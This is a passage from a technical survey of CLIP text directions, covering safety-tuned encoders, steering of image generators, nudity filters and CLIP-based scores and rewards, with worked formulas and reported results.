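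Safe-CLIP treated every rewritten caption and generated image as harmful. Poppi and colleagues labelled the two separately, using automatic classifiers, and found that both were harmful in only 52.3% of the generated pairs. ShieldCLIP pulls a harmful caption or image towards the original CLIP embedding of its safe counterpart, and keeps safe ones close to their own original embeddings. For a harmful caption with the new embedding $t'$, whose safe counterpart had the original embedding $t_0$, this part of the loss is

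$$-\,t' \cdot t_0 ,$$

which is lowest when $t' = t_0$. Other terms keep images and texts aligned. The training adds small trainable matrices to every transformer layer of both encoders.

On I2P, a set of about 4,700 web prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced harmful images at a rate of 38.1% with the original CLIP text encoder, 21.8% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. The classifiers used for these measurements had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, so Poppi and colleagues repeated the test with a separate classifier, LlavaGuard, and found rates of 24.8%, 11.5% and 1.8%.

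This success makes a direction from "unsafe" to "safe" less reliable. If training worked perfectly, a harmful caption and its safe counterpart would have the same embedding. A direction computed before retraining would then give both the same score and could no longer detect the harmful one. Recomputing the direction may not help either. Suppose the means of the safe and unsafe anchors originally differ by 0.5 because of the concept and by 0.05, at right angles to it, because of wording. The direction is then about 6 degrees off. If retraining shrinks the concept difference to 0.05 and leaves the wording difference unchanged, the new direction is 45 degrees off, and after it is scaled to length one, its length no longer shows that the concept difference shrank.

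Safety training deliberately brings separate embeddings together. An orthogonal map cannot undo this because it preserves distances. The results of Gupta and colleagues apply to models trained independently to match images with texts, but Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP have a different objective.

Directions for unrelated concepts, such as day and night, are more likely to survive because ShieldCLIP's training is meant to preserve safe content. How well it does this depends on how the loss terms are weighted. The table shows four versions that Poppi and colleagues trained. The first two columns of results show how often a harmful query retrieved a harmful item, and the third shows the rate of harmful images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three were measured on the team's own test set. The last column shows the FID on ordinary COCO captions (lower is better).

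| Version | Harmful images retrieved by text | Harmful texts retrieved by image | Harmful images generated | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preservation | 18.9% | 34.5% | 3.3% | 15.1 |
| ShieldCLIP as released | 3.5% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 17.8 |
| Strong redirection | 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 19.6 |
| Cosine terms only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 80.3 |

The "cosine terms only" version keeps the terms that pull individual embeddings towards their targets but drops those that match images with texts. Its results show that text and image behaviour can differ. SafeR-CLIP, another safety-tuned encoder that Poppi and colleagues tested, has a similar imbalance. With nude photos as the harmful images, it reduced harmful retrieval by text from 57.1% to 0.0% but increased harmful retrieval by image from 65.6% to 70.3%.

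Comparing old and new text embeddings is not a sufficient check. After any retraining, one should embed the anchors again, compute the difference between their means, and compare its length with that of the old difference before normalizing. If the new difference is much shorter, the encoder may have lost some of the concept. One should then score labelled images with the new encoder, since a direction can look intact on texts and still fail on images.

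## Steering a model along a text direction

Steering means changing a representation, or the target it is trained towards, along a concept direction. With an image generator, one can shift the embedding it takes as input, retrain its weights so that its pictures change along the direction, or leave the weights unchanged and correct each picture as it is generated.

### Shifting the input embedding

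The decoder that Ramesh and colleagues trained takes a CLIP image embedding as input, so changing the embedding changes the picture. They edit pictures with what they call text diffs. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, they encode "a photo of a landscape in winter" and "a photo of a landscape in fall". If the embeddings are $t_0$ and $t_1$, the text diff is

$$v = \frac{t_1 - t_0}{\lVert t_1 - t_0 \rVert},$$

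a difference of means with one anchor on each side. They then rotate the picture's embedding $x$ towards $v$ by spherical interpolation:

$$x_\theta = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,x + \frac{\sin(\theta\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,v .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between $x$ and $v$, and $\theta$ is the fraction of the way from $x$ to $v$, not an angle. Ramesh and colleagues increase $\theta$ from 0 to a maximum, typically between 0.25 and 0.50. If $x$ and $v$ are at a right angle, that maximum turns the embedding by 22.5 to 45 degrees.

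Such a turn is large compared with the differences between real pictures. In OpenAI's example, a gap of 0.055 between the picture's cosines with "a diagram" and "a dog" was enough to make CLIP almost certain. If those two texts had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, their difference would have length 0.63, and the picture's inner product with the normalized difference $v$ would be about 0.09. A picture with an inner product of -0.09 is 95 degrees from $v$. Turning it with $\theta = 0.25$ brings it to 71 degrees, where its inner product is 0.32, well above the 0.09 of the picture that CLIP classified with near certainty. The decoder evidently works on embeddings that no real picture would have.

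Ramesh and colleagues first run the decoder's sampling process backwards to find the noise from which it would reproduce the original picture. They then decode every rotated embedding from that noise to preserve details of the picture that the embedding leaves out. Their examples include an adult lion that becomes a cub and a Victorian house that becomes a modern one.

Ramesh and colleagues give no success rate, and their examples don't show that using the difference between captions was necessary. They also tried replacing the first caption with "a photo", or leaving it out, and report that both worked well. Without a first caption, $v$ is the embedding of the new caption, which includes the average text embedding. The method needs a generator that takes CLIP image embeddings as input, and Stable Diffusion doesn't take them.

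### Adding and rescaling

A simpler way to steer an embedding is to add a multiple of the direction and scale the result back to length one. Let $u$ be a unit embedding, $v$ a unit direction, $c = u \cdot v$ their inner product and $a > 0$ the strength. The steered embedding is

$$u' = \frac{u + av}{\lVert u + av \rVert} .$$

The squared length of $u + av$ is $1 + 2ac + a^2$, and its inner product with $v$ is $c + a$. The new score is therefore

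$$u' \cdot v = \frac{c + a}{\sqrt{1 + 2ac + a^2}} .$$

For $c = -0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, this is $0.3/\sqrt{1.05}$, or about 0.29. The embedding has moved from the negative side of the direction to the positive side.

This change says nothing about the concept. The derivative of the new score with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{1 - c^2}{(1 + 2ac + a^2)^{3/2}},$$

which is positive for every unit vector $v$ that isn't parallel to $u$. Adding more of any vector makes the embedding more similar to that vector. The table compares the example with a random direction, whose inner product with an embedding in 768 dimensions will usually be within 0.07 of zero.

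| Strength $a$ | Score for $c = -0.2$ | Score for a random direction, $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A rising score is therefore not evidence that $v$ represents the concept it is named after. This also applies to spherical interpolation, which follows the same arc from $u$ to $v$ and differs only in its measure of strength.

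A more informative test uses a second direction $w$, built from anchors that played no part in $v$. The steered embedding's score along $w$ is

$$u' \cdot w = \frac{u \cdot w + a\,(v \cdot w)}{\sqrt{1 + 2ac + a^2}} .$$

Suppose $u \cdot w = -0.1$ and $v \cdot w = 0.6$. With $c = -0.2$ and $a = 0.5$ as before, the score along $w$ rises from -0.10 to about 0.20. If $v$ were random, $v \cdot w$ and $c$ would be near zero, and the score would rise only to about -0.09. This test can still mislead if both anchor sets have the same flaw. A better test is to decode the steered embedding and have people, or a detector not based on CLIP, judge the picture. A random direction of the same strength should be tested the same way, because a large enough disturbance of any kind may remove the concept along with much else.

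### Retraining the generator

Text directions can also serve as training targets. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) adapted a generator of dog photos to produce cats, and a generator of faces to produce sketches, without using any example images of cats or sketches. It started from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a random code $w$ into a picture.

A generator can be trained to minimise the cosine distance between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and a target text such as "cat". Gal and colleagues call this the global loss and found that it fails in two ways. The generator can add small patterns of pixels that raise CLIP's score without making the picture look more like a cat. It can also collapse, producing nearly the same picture for every input code. The global loss doesn't discourage this, because it is lowest when the generator always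 repeats whichever picture is closest to the text.

Their solution uses two copies of the generator. One stays frozen and the other is trained, and both receive the same code. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ as CLIP's image and text encoders, the changes in image and text are

$$\Delta I = E_I(G_{\text{train}}(w)) - E_I(G_{\text{frozen}}(w)), \qquad \Delta T = E_T(\text{"cat"}) - E_T(\text{"dog"}),$$

and the directional loss is

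$$L = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I \rVert\, \lVert \Delta T \rVert} .$$

The loss is zero when the image embedding changes in the same direction as the text embedding. Subtracting two embeddings from the same modality cancels their shared average, so the modality gap matters less here than in the global loss.

The directional loss also penalises collapse. Suppose the trained generator always produces a picture with embedding $y$. The loss can then be zero only if $y - x$ is parallel to $\Delta T$ for the embedding $x$ of every original picture, which would put all the original embeddings on one line. The embeddings of dogs of different breeds and in different poses don't lie on one line, so the loss stays above zero.

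The penalty for collapse is weak when the shift is long compared with the differences among the original pictures. In an invented two-dimensional example that ignores the scaling to length one, let $\Delta T$ point along the first axis, and let two dog pictures have embeddings (0, 0.3) and (0, -0.3). Moving them to (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, -0.3) gives a loss of zero. If both collapse to (0.5, 0), the changes are (0.5, -0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), each with a cosine of 0.86 to $\Delta T$, and the loss is 0.14. If both collapse to (2, 0), the loss is 0.01.

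Gal and colleagues argue that the directional loss also makes it harder to fool CLIP with pixel patterns, because the patterns would have to work for every latent code. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a single pattern that shifted all embeddings along $\Delta T$ would satisfy the loss as well as actually turning the images into cats.

In their comparison, the global loss failed to produce meaningful pictures for any of the changes they tried. They also projected the embeddings of real and generated dogs and cats onto a plane, where the generated pictures clustered together under the global loss but stayed spread out under the directional loss. This evidence is visual, since the measurements of quality and diversity compare the method with generators trained on a few cat photos, not with the global loss. In 1,200 judgments by 218 people, the method beat most of those trained on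 5 or 10 photos in quality, and its pictures were more varied than those of methods trained on 100.

Large changes of shape needed longer training, which made the generator unstable, so Gal and colleagues trained only a few layers at a time. They chose these layers by freezing the generator, adjusting the codes under the global loss, and picking the layers whose codes changed most. The global loss is less harmful here because a frozen generator mostly produces realistic pictures. Even so, a dog generator adapted to produce cats still produced some dogs and animals in between, and they needed another network to steer the codes towards the cats. The directional loss may be partly responsible, since it compares directions but not lengths, and a small step towards "cat" can score almost as well as a large one.

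Collapse remained a problem in later work. *Text Driven Generative Domain Adaptation with Spectral Consistency Regularization* (2023) calls it the main challenge of adapting GANs by text and attributes it to text embeddings that mix the new domain's style with its content. For instance, the embedding of a style might also contain information about the subjects usually shown in that style, and the loss would push every picture towards them. *Improving Diversity in Zero Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations* (2023) replaces the single direction with several. It learns small changes to the target text's embedding that differ from one another but keep its meaning, then matches the average and spread of the image changes to those of the resulting directions.

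### The same loss in a diffusion model

*DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) applies the directional loss to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The method partly converts a real photo to noise with a deterministic process that the model can reverse almost exactly. It then fine-tunes the model so that the reversed process returns the photo with a change, for instance from "face" to "angry face". A second loss term penalises pixel differences from the original and, for some face edits, differences in identity as measured by a face recognition network. Fine-tuning takes one to seven minutes.

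In a survey with 6,000 votes from 50 people, participants preferred DiffusionCLIP's edits to StyleGAN-NADA's 62% of the time on ordinary portraits and 73% on portraits with unusual poses or details. Both methods use the directional loss, so something else must explain the difference, probably that the diffusion model reproduces the original photo better. Its average pixel error was 0.020 to 0.024, compared with 0.061 to 0.092 for the methods that look for a matching code in a GAN.

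Kim and colleagues also report a directional similarity, the cosine between the change in the image and the change in the text. Training raises this similarity, so it is weak evidence of success, but the values were still low. DiffusionCLIP reached 0.17 for faces and 0.20 for churches, and StyleGAN-NADA reached 0.16 and 0.15. Even at 0.20, the image change is almost 80 degrees from the text change. That is closer than a random direction would be, but most of the movement in CLIP's space was in directions the text didn't specify.

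### Guiding the sampling process

A diffusion model's many steps allow a correction at each one, without any change to the weights. In *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), a text-to-image model from OpenAI, the correction is the gradient of a CLIP score. At each step the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly less noisy picture. CLIP guidance moves the mean:

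$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t) \cdot g(c)\big) .$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $c$ is the caption and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. The gradient gives the pixel changes that make the picture's embedding more similar to the caption's. Ordinary CLIP models have not learned to encode noisy pictures, so Nichol and colleagues trained new CLIP models to do so.

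They compared this with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP. The generator predicts the noise $\epsilon$ twice, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big) .$$

For the same FID, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting weaknesses of CLIP rather than matching the caption better, so they asked people to compare pictures. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, with higher ratings being better.

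| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | -88.6 | -106.2 |
| CLIP | -73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These differences mean that classifier-free guidance won about 71% of comparisons with CLIP guidance on realism and 62% on the match with the caption. CLIP guidance did match captions better than no guidance. But people preferred classifier-free guidance, which raised the CLIP score less, so the score exaggerated how much CLIP guidance had improved the pictures. This is the practical counterpart of the add-and-rescale result, since optimising a score raises it whether or not the pictures get better.

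### Steering away from a blacklist

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, returned to CLIP's gradients for a different purpose. Their generator already follows the caption, and CLIP only has to keep it away from unwanted content. They start from the distribution

$$p_{\text{safe}}(x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, e^{-\lambda E(x)}, \qquad E(x) = \log p(y^* \mid x),$$

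where $y^*$ is the unwanted concept and $E$ is called the energy. With $\lambda = 1$, this divides each picture's probability by the probability that it contains the concept. A picture with a 90% chance of containing it then loses a factor of nine relative to one with a 10% chance.

To estimate the energy, Tan and colleagues compare the picture's CLIP embedding with two lists of texts. For nudity, the blacklist has 17 words, and the other list consists of the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, such as "apple" and "bed". If $y^+_m$ and $y^-_n$ are the embeddings of the $M$ and $N$ texts on the two lists, the score is

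$$H(x) = \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} e^{x \cdot y^+_m/\tau} - \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e^{x \cdot y^-_n/\tau} .$$

With one text on each list, this reduces to $x \cdot (y^+ - y^-)/\tau$, the inner product with a text direction. With longer lists, the gradient with respect to the embedding $x$ is still a difference between two averages of text embeddings, but each average gives more weight to the texts that best match the picture. If two blacklisted words have cosines of 0.25 and 0.22 with the picture, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the first gets about 20 times the weight of the second. The steering direction therefore depends on the picture, unlike a difference of means, which weights all anchors equally.

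Each sampling step proceeds as follows:

1. The generator advances one step and estimates what the finished picture would look like without noise.
2. CLIP encodes this estimate, and the method computes $H$.
3. If $H$ is above zero, the method adds some fresh noise and moves the picture against the gradient of $H$. Otherwise it leaves the picture alone.

With the noise-free estimate, the ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 works without the special training that GLIDE needed. The estimates show recognisable people by about the tenth of 50 steps, so the approach works early enough to matter.

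Tan and colleagues tested the method on four collections of prompts designed to elicit nudity. The table shows the share of pictures that NudeNet, a separate nudity detector, classified as unsafe, and the FID for ordinary COCO captions.

| Generator | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.5 |
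| with CLIP steering | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 70.1% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 57.0% | 29.0 |
| with CLIP steering | 22.4% | 21.5% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 56.3 |

These results are stronger evidence than a falling CLIP score, because the steering did not use NudeNet. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the method hardly affected ordinary pictures and increased the time per picture from 4.0 to 6.7 seconds. Replacing CLIP with a chat model asked whether the picture contains nudity lowered the rates further on three of the four collections, but took 10.3 seconds per picture.

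FID worsened much more on Stable Diffusion 3, where it almost doubled, although Tan and colleagues describe it as slightly degraded. Since the method changes a picture only when $H$ is above zero, it must have intervened on many harmless captions. A likely reason is that $H$ only measures whether the blacklist matches better than the CIFAR-100 names, so it can be above zero for a harmless picture that resembles neither list. Tan and colleagues also observed fine, unwanted textures in some steered pictures, which they attribute to the generator leaving its normal sampling path. The textures could also be a mild form of the pixel patterns that Gal and colleagues found.

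The method can also block named people. In a test with ten celebrities, steering away from one name lowered recognition of that person while largely preserving recognition of the others, and the method still worked with nine names blacklisted. The test measured recognition with CLIP ViT-B/32, which differs from the model used for steering. But OpenAI trained both in the same way, so they may share weaknesses that a detector like NudeNet would not have.

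### Directions from language models

Some steering vectors resemble text directions but don't come from CLIP's text space. A chat model that accepts pictures is built around a language model, often called its language backbone. One can run the backbone on two sets of prompts, subtract one set's average internal state from the other's, and add the difference to the states while the chat model answers a question about a picture. This vector is a difference of means, but the states belong to one layer of a language model, usually don't have length one, and were never trained to match image embeddings by cosine similarity. If steering with the vector works, that shows the backbone represents the concept in a usable way, but it doesn't show whether a CLIP direction for the same concept would work.

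Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from a language model to image generators. They ran 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts through a language model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts in each pair differed only in the unsafe element. For example, one described a man lying on a pavement and the other a bloodied corpse lying there. They averaged the differences between the model's representations of the paired prompts to get the direction. They then encoded about 27,000 harmless texts with both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a map between the two spaces. One version of the map was orthogonal, like the map Gupta and colleagues fitted between CLIP models. Another was a linear map fitted by ridge regression, which could also stretch the space.

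Finally, Poppi and colleagues rescaled the mapped direction to a length suited to the target space and added a multiple of it to every token's state. In FLUX.1 they steered only the T5 encoder, and the other generators use language models from the Qwen family, so none of the target encoders was CLIP's.

The table shows the share of pictures generated from the I2P prompts that were unsafe, with the FID for harmless captions in brackets. The "native" direction comes from running the safe and unsafe prompts through the target encoder itself.

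| Direction added | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Random | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |
| Native | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| Llama, orthogonal map | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
| Llama, ridge regression | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |

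The random direction shows why such a control is necessary. It had little effect on the two FLUX.1 models, but it cut unsafe pictures by more than 40% on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. It also made those two models' harmless pictures worse, so part of the apparent gain in safety probably came from disrupting the prompt. The orthogonal map's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo should be read with the same caution, because the FID more than doubled.

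However, the transferred directions do more than disrupt prompts. On both Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the ridge regression direction produced fewer unsafe pictures than the random one and did less damage to harmless ones. Poppi and colleagues also used the orthogonal map to steer a video generator with the direction from Llama. The share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% at strength -3, which pushes towards unsafe content, to about 7% at strength 5. If the direction only disrupted prompts, one would expect fewer unsafe videos at both negative and positive strengths.

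## Scoring images and prompts against text

Scoring computes a number from an embedding without changing it. The number can rank a batch of images, trigger a filter, or serve as the reward for training another model. The simplest score compares an image with one text. Scores that use two texts measure along the direction between them, where the texts describe either opposites or a starting point and a goal.

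### Similarity to one text

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to grade captions written by machines. Most earlier metrics compared a caption with several that people had written for the same picture. Such references are expensive to collect, and a good caption loses marks if it uses different words. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the caption. If $x$ is the image embedding and $t$ the caption's embedding, both of length one,

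$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(x \cdot t,\, 0) .$$

The factor of 2.5 only makes the numbers easier to read. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and never a negative one, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over roughly 0 to 1. The score's formal maximum is 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025).

The main test used 17,000 expert ratings of captions from the Flickr8K dataset. Hessel and colleagues measured each metric's agreement with these ratings using Kendall's tau, which compares how often two rankings put a pair in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. Multiplied by 100, tau was 51.2 for CLIPScore. It was 44.9 for SPICE, a standard metric, and 50.1 for the best earlier metric they tested, both of which used four or five reference captions. RefCLIPScore, a version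 of CLIPScore that also uses references, reached 53.0.

A single similarity score is better at catching wrong captions than at choosing between right ones. Given two human-written captions, one of them wrong for the picture, CLIPScore rated the right one higher 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, the caption it rated higher was the one most human judges chose only 56.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the reference-based metric CIDEr. That comparison somewhat favours CIDEr, because the judges had seen a reference caption instead of the picture. In another test, where one caption had a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore rated the true caption higher in 87.2% of cases.

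CLIPScore has since become a routine metric. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses it as one of its metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes. Other recent work tests its limits. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) applies it to captions in several languages, and the conformal risk control paper tries to attach a reliable uncertainty estimate to each score.

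### Preference between two opposite texts

A single text works badly for judging how good a photo looks. "A rich image" may mean one with a lot of detail or one that shows wealth, and the similarity mixes the two. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, therefore paired each prompt with its opposite. Their method, CLIP-IQA, compares a picture with "Good photo." ($t_1$) and "Bad photo." ($t_2$):

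$$q = \frac{e^{x \cdot t_1}}{e^{x \cdot t_1} + e^{x \cdot t_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot (t_1 - t_2)}} .$$

The right-hand form shows that $q$ depends only on the image's inner product with a text direction. The formula as printed uses unscaled cosines, which keeps $q$ very close to 0.5. If the image's cosine with "Good photo." is 0.02 higher than with "Bad photo.", $q$ is 0.505. With the multiplier of 100 that CLIP uses for classification, the same difference gives 0.88, but the ranking of images doesn't change.

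CLIP-IQA was not trained on quality ratings, but its ranking of the photos in KonIQ-10k had a Spearman correlation of 0.695 with people's ratings of their quality. BRISQUE, an older method based on hand-designed features, reached 0.705, and the best networks trained on KonIQ-10k's own ratings reached about 0.92. On smartphone photos, CLIP-IQA did better than BRISQUE, with 0.738 compared with 0.484.

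They depend heavily on the wording, however:

| Prompt pair | Correlation on KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|
| "Good photo." / "Bad photo." | 0.695 |
| "High definition photo." / "Low definition photo." | 0.592 |
| "High quality photo." / "Low quality photo." | 0.537 |
| "There is good in the photo." / "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 |
| "A photo of good." / "A photo of bad." | 0.116 |

The last two pairs are odd English and seem to describe what is in the picture rather than how good it is. The drop to 0.537 is more worrying, because "High quality photo." is a natural way to say what the researchers wanted to measure.

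Wang and colleagues also raised the correlation to 0.895 by tuning the two prompts on KonIQ-10k's ratings while keeping CLIP's weights fixed. The weak point is therefore the choice of direction, since CLIP's image embeddings evidently contain much more information about quality than the direction from "bad" to "good" extracts.

The same method can score moods. Wang and colleagues used prompt pairs such as "Happy photo." and "Sad photo.", then showed 25 people 15 pairs of pictures for each of five attributes. CLIP-IQA's judgments matched theirs about 80% of the time. For quality, a single good/bad score doesn't show why an image scored low, so *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) uses separate prompt pairs for sharpness, noise and brightness.

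### Position between a baseline and a goal

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot to kneel. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. A formula that rewards kneeling is hard to write by hand, so they rendered an image of the robot at each step and rewarded its CLIP similarity to the text "a humanoid robot kneeling".

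That similarity also depends on the background, the lighting and everything else in the picture. To reduce this, they added a baseline text, "a humanoid robot". Let $g$ be the embedding of the goal text, $b$ that of the baseline text, and $L$ the line through both. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \beta\,\mathrm{proj}_L x + (1-\beta)\,x - g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L x$ is the point on the line closest to the image embedding $x$, and $\beta$ is a number from 0 to 1.

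The formula becomes clearer if we split the difference between image and goal into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. Let $d = (g-b)/\lVert g-b \rVert$ and $x - g = h\,d + e$, where $e$ is at right angles to $d$. Then

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h^2 + (1-\beta)^2 \lVert e \rVert^2\right) .$$

Raising $\beta$ only reduces the penalty for being off the line. With $\beta = 0$ the reward is the ordinary cosine $x \cdot g$, and with $\beta = 1$ it depends only on the position along the line.

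Suppose the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an invented number). One frame shows the robot kneeling against a cluttered background, and another shows it standing against a plain one.

| Frame | $x \cdot g$ | $x \cdot b$ | Reward, $\beta = 0$ | Reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | Reward, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, cluttered | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.803 | 0.991 |
| Standing, plain | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.250 | 0.797 | 0.980 |

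Plain similarity gives the standing robot a higher reward because its image is closer to both texts. Projecting onto the line reverses the order. Since $h$ is squared, an image could in principle go past the goal and lose reward. This is unlikely to matter here, because the goal text lies at 0.22 along $d$ and the two images at 0.09 and 0.02. The reward at $\beta = 1$ therefore ranks images by $x \cdot d$.

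The robot learned five of eight tasks with a success rate of 100%, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. A run counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time, as judged by one person. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" stayed at zero. All these results used $\beta = 0$, so they are evidence for plain similarity, not for the baseline. To test the baseline, Rocamonde and colleagues compared the rewards for kneeling with human labels of which frames showed the goal, using the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and label. The baseline text reduced this distance for every model size, and most for small models, but they did not show that it improves the robot's performance.

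The robot's success rate depended heavily on both the encoder and the look of the simulation. The robot learned to kneel only with ViT-bigG, the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was zero. The rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with both more realistic colours and a better camera angle. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models of the CLIP family gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents.

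### Filters with a fixed list of concepts

Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses the same kind of similarity to screen finished pictures. It encodes each picture with CLIP, compares the embedding with stored embeddings of a fixed list of unwanted concepts, and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) moved such a check into the sampling process. At each step, the method compares an estimate of the finished picture with a list of concepts. If the closest concept has a cosine similarity of at least 0.23, the method moves the picture away from that concept. Unlike the blacklist method of Tan and colleagues, it has no list of harmless texts for comparison, so it applies the cut-off to the raw cosine.

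Correction with the concepts "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful" reduced the share of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts from 15.9% to 5.3%. Using the concepts from Stable Diffusion's own filter reduced it to 6.6%, but did not make the pictures safer by a broader measure. Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, flagged 35.9% of them, up from 30.8% without any correction. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that the filter's concepts cover only sexual content, and that the correction may have made some pictures look more disturbing by lowering their quality.

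### The safety direction in SafeDiffusion-R1

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) use a text direction both to score prompts and to change the reward for training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wanted to train it on explicit prompts as well as ordinary ones, so that it would learn what to draw when someone asks for nudity. But an ordinary reward for matching the prompt would teach it to draw nudity more accurately.

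The method, published in May 2026, starts from eight anchor phrases. Five are safe: "appropriate image", "a safe", "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The three unsafe phrases are "pornographic material", "explicit sexual content and nudity", and a phrase about naked people having sex. Kumar and colleagues compute the safety direction $v$ once, before training, as the difference of means between the two sets.

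The reward uses embeddings from HPSv2, the CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images. HPSv2 has a ViT-H-14 backbone, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with OpenAI's smaller ViT-L text encoder. The project's model card, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), calls the training target stationary because the encoder (HPSv2's) is frozen.

The reward depends on whether the prompt itself looks unsafe. Let $t$ be the prompt's embedding and $x$ that of a generated picture. Equation 5 of the paper amounts to

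$$r = \begin{cases} x \cdot t' & \text{if } t \cdot v < 0, \\ x \cdot t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad t' = \frac{t + a v}{\lVert t + a v \rVert}, \qquad a = 0.5 .$$

A prompt with a negative safety score gets a target shifted towards the safe phrases. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to generate an image from an explicit prompt that matches the shifted target. After training, it runs without HPSv2 or the direction.

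Expanding the steered reward shows what it asks for:

$$x \cdot t' = \frac{x \cdot t + a\,(x \cdot v)}{\lVert t + a v \rVert} .$$

The denominator is the same for every picture of a given prompt, so steering the target amounts to adding half of its safety score $x \cdot v$ to each picture's match with the prompt. A clothed picture scores higher overall than an explicit one if it gains more than twice as much in safety score as it loses in prompt match.

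### An equation and an algorithm that disagree

The paper's printed algorithm for the reward leaves out the condition. It adds $a v$ to the embedding of every prompt, whereas Equation 5 changes only prompts with a negative score. The difference is considerable. A harmless prompt with a safety score of 0.1 keeps its target under Equation 5. Under the algorithm, its target has a cosine of

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1 + 0.25}} = 0.90$$

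with the original embedding, which is a turn of about 25 degrees. The generator would then earn a bonus for looking "safe" on every prompt, including requests for two dogs or a red bicycle.

Kumar and colleagues probably intended Equation 5, since both their explanation of the method and the model card mention steering only for unsafe prompts. The algorithm also takes the strength $a$ as an input, so a program could set it to zero for harmless prompts. But anyone who implemented the algorithm as printed would get a different reward. Under Equation 5, setting the boundary at zero matters because a prompt at -0.01 gets the full shift and one at 0.01 gets none.

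### Comparing pictures of the same prompt

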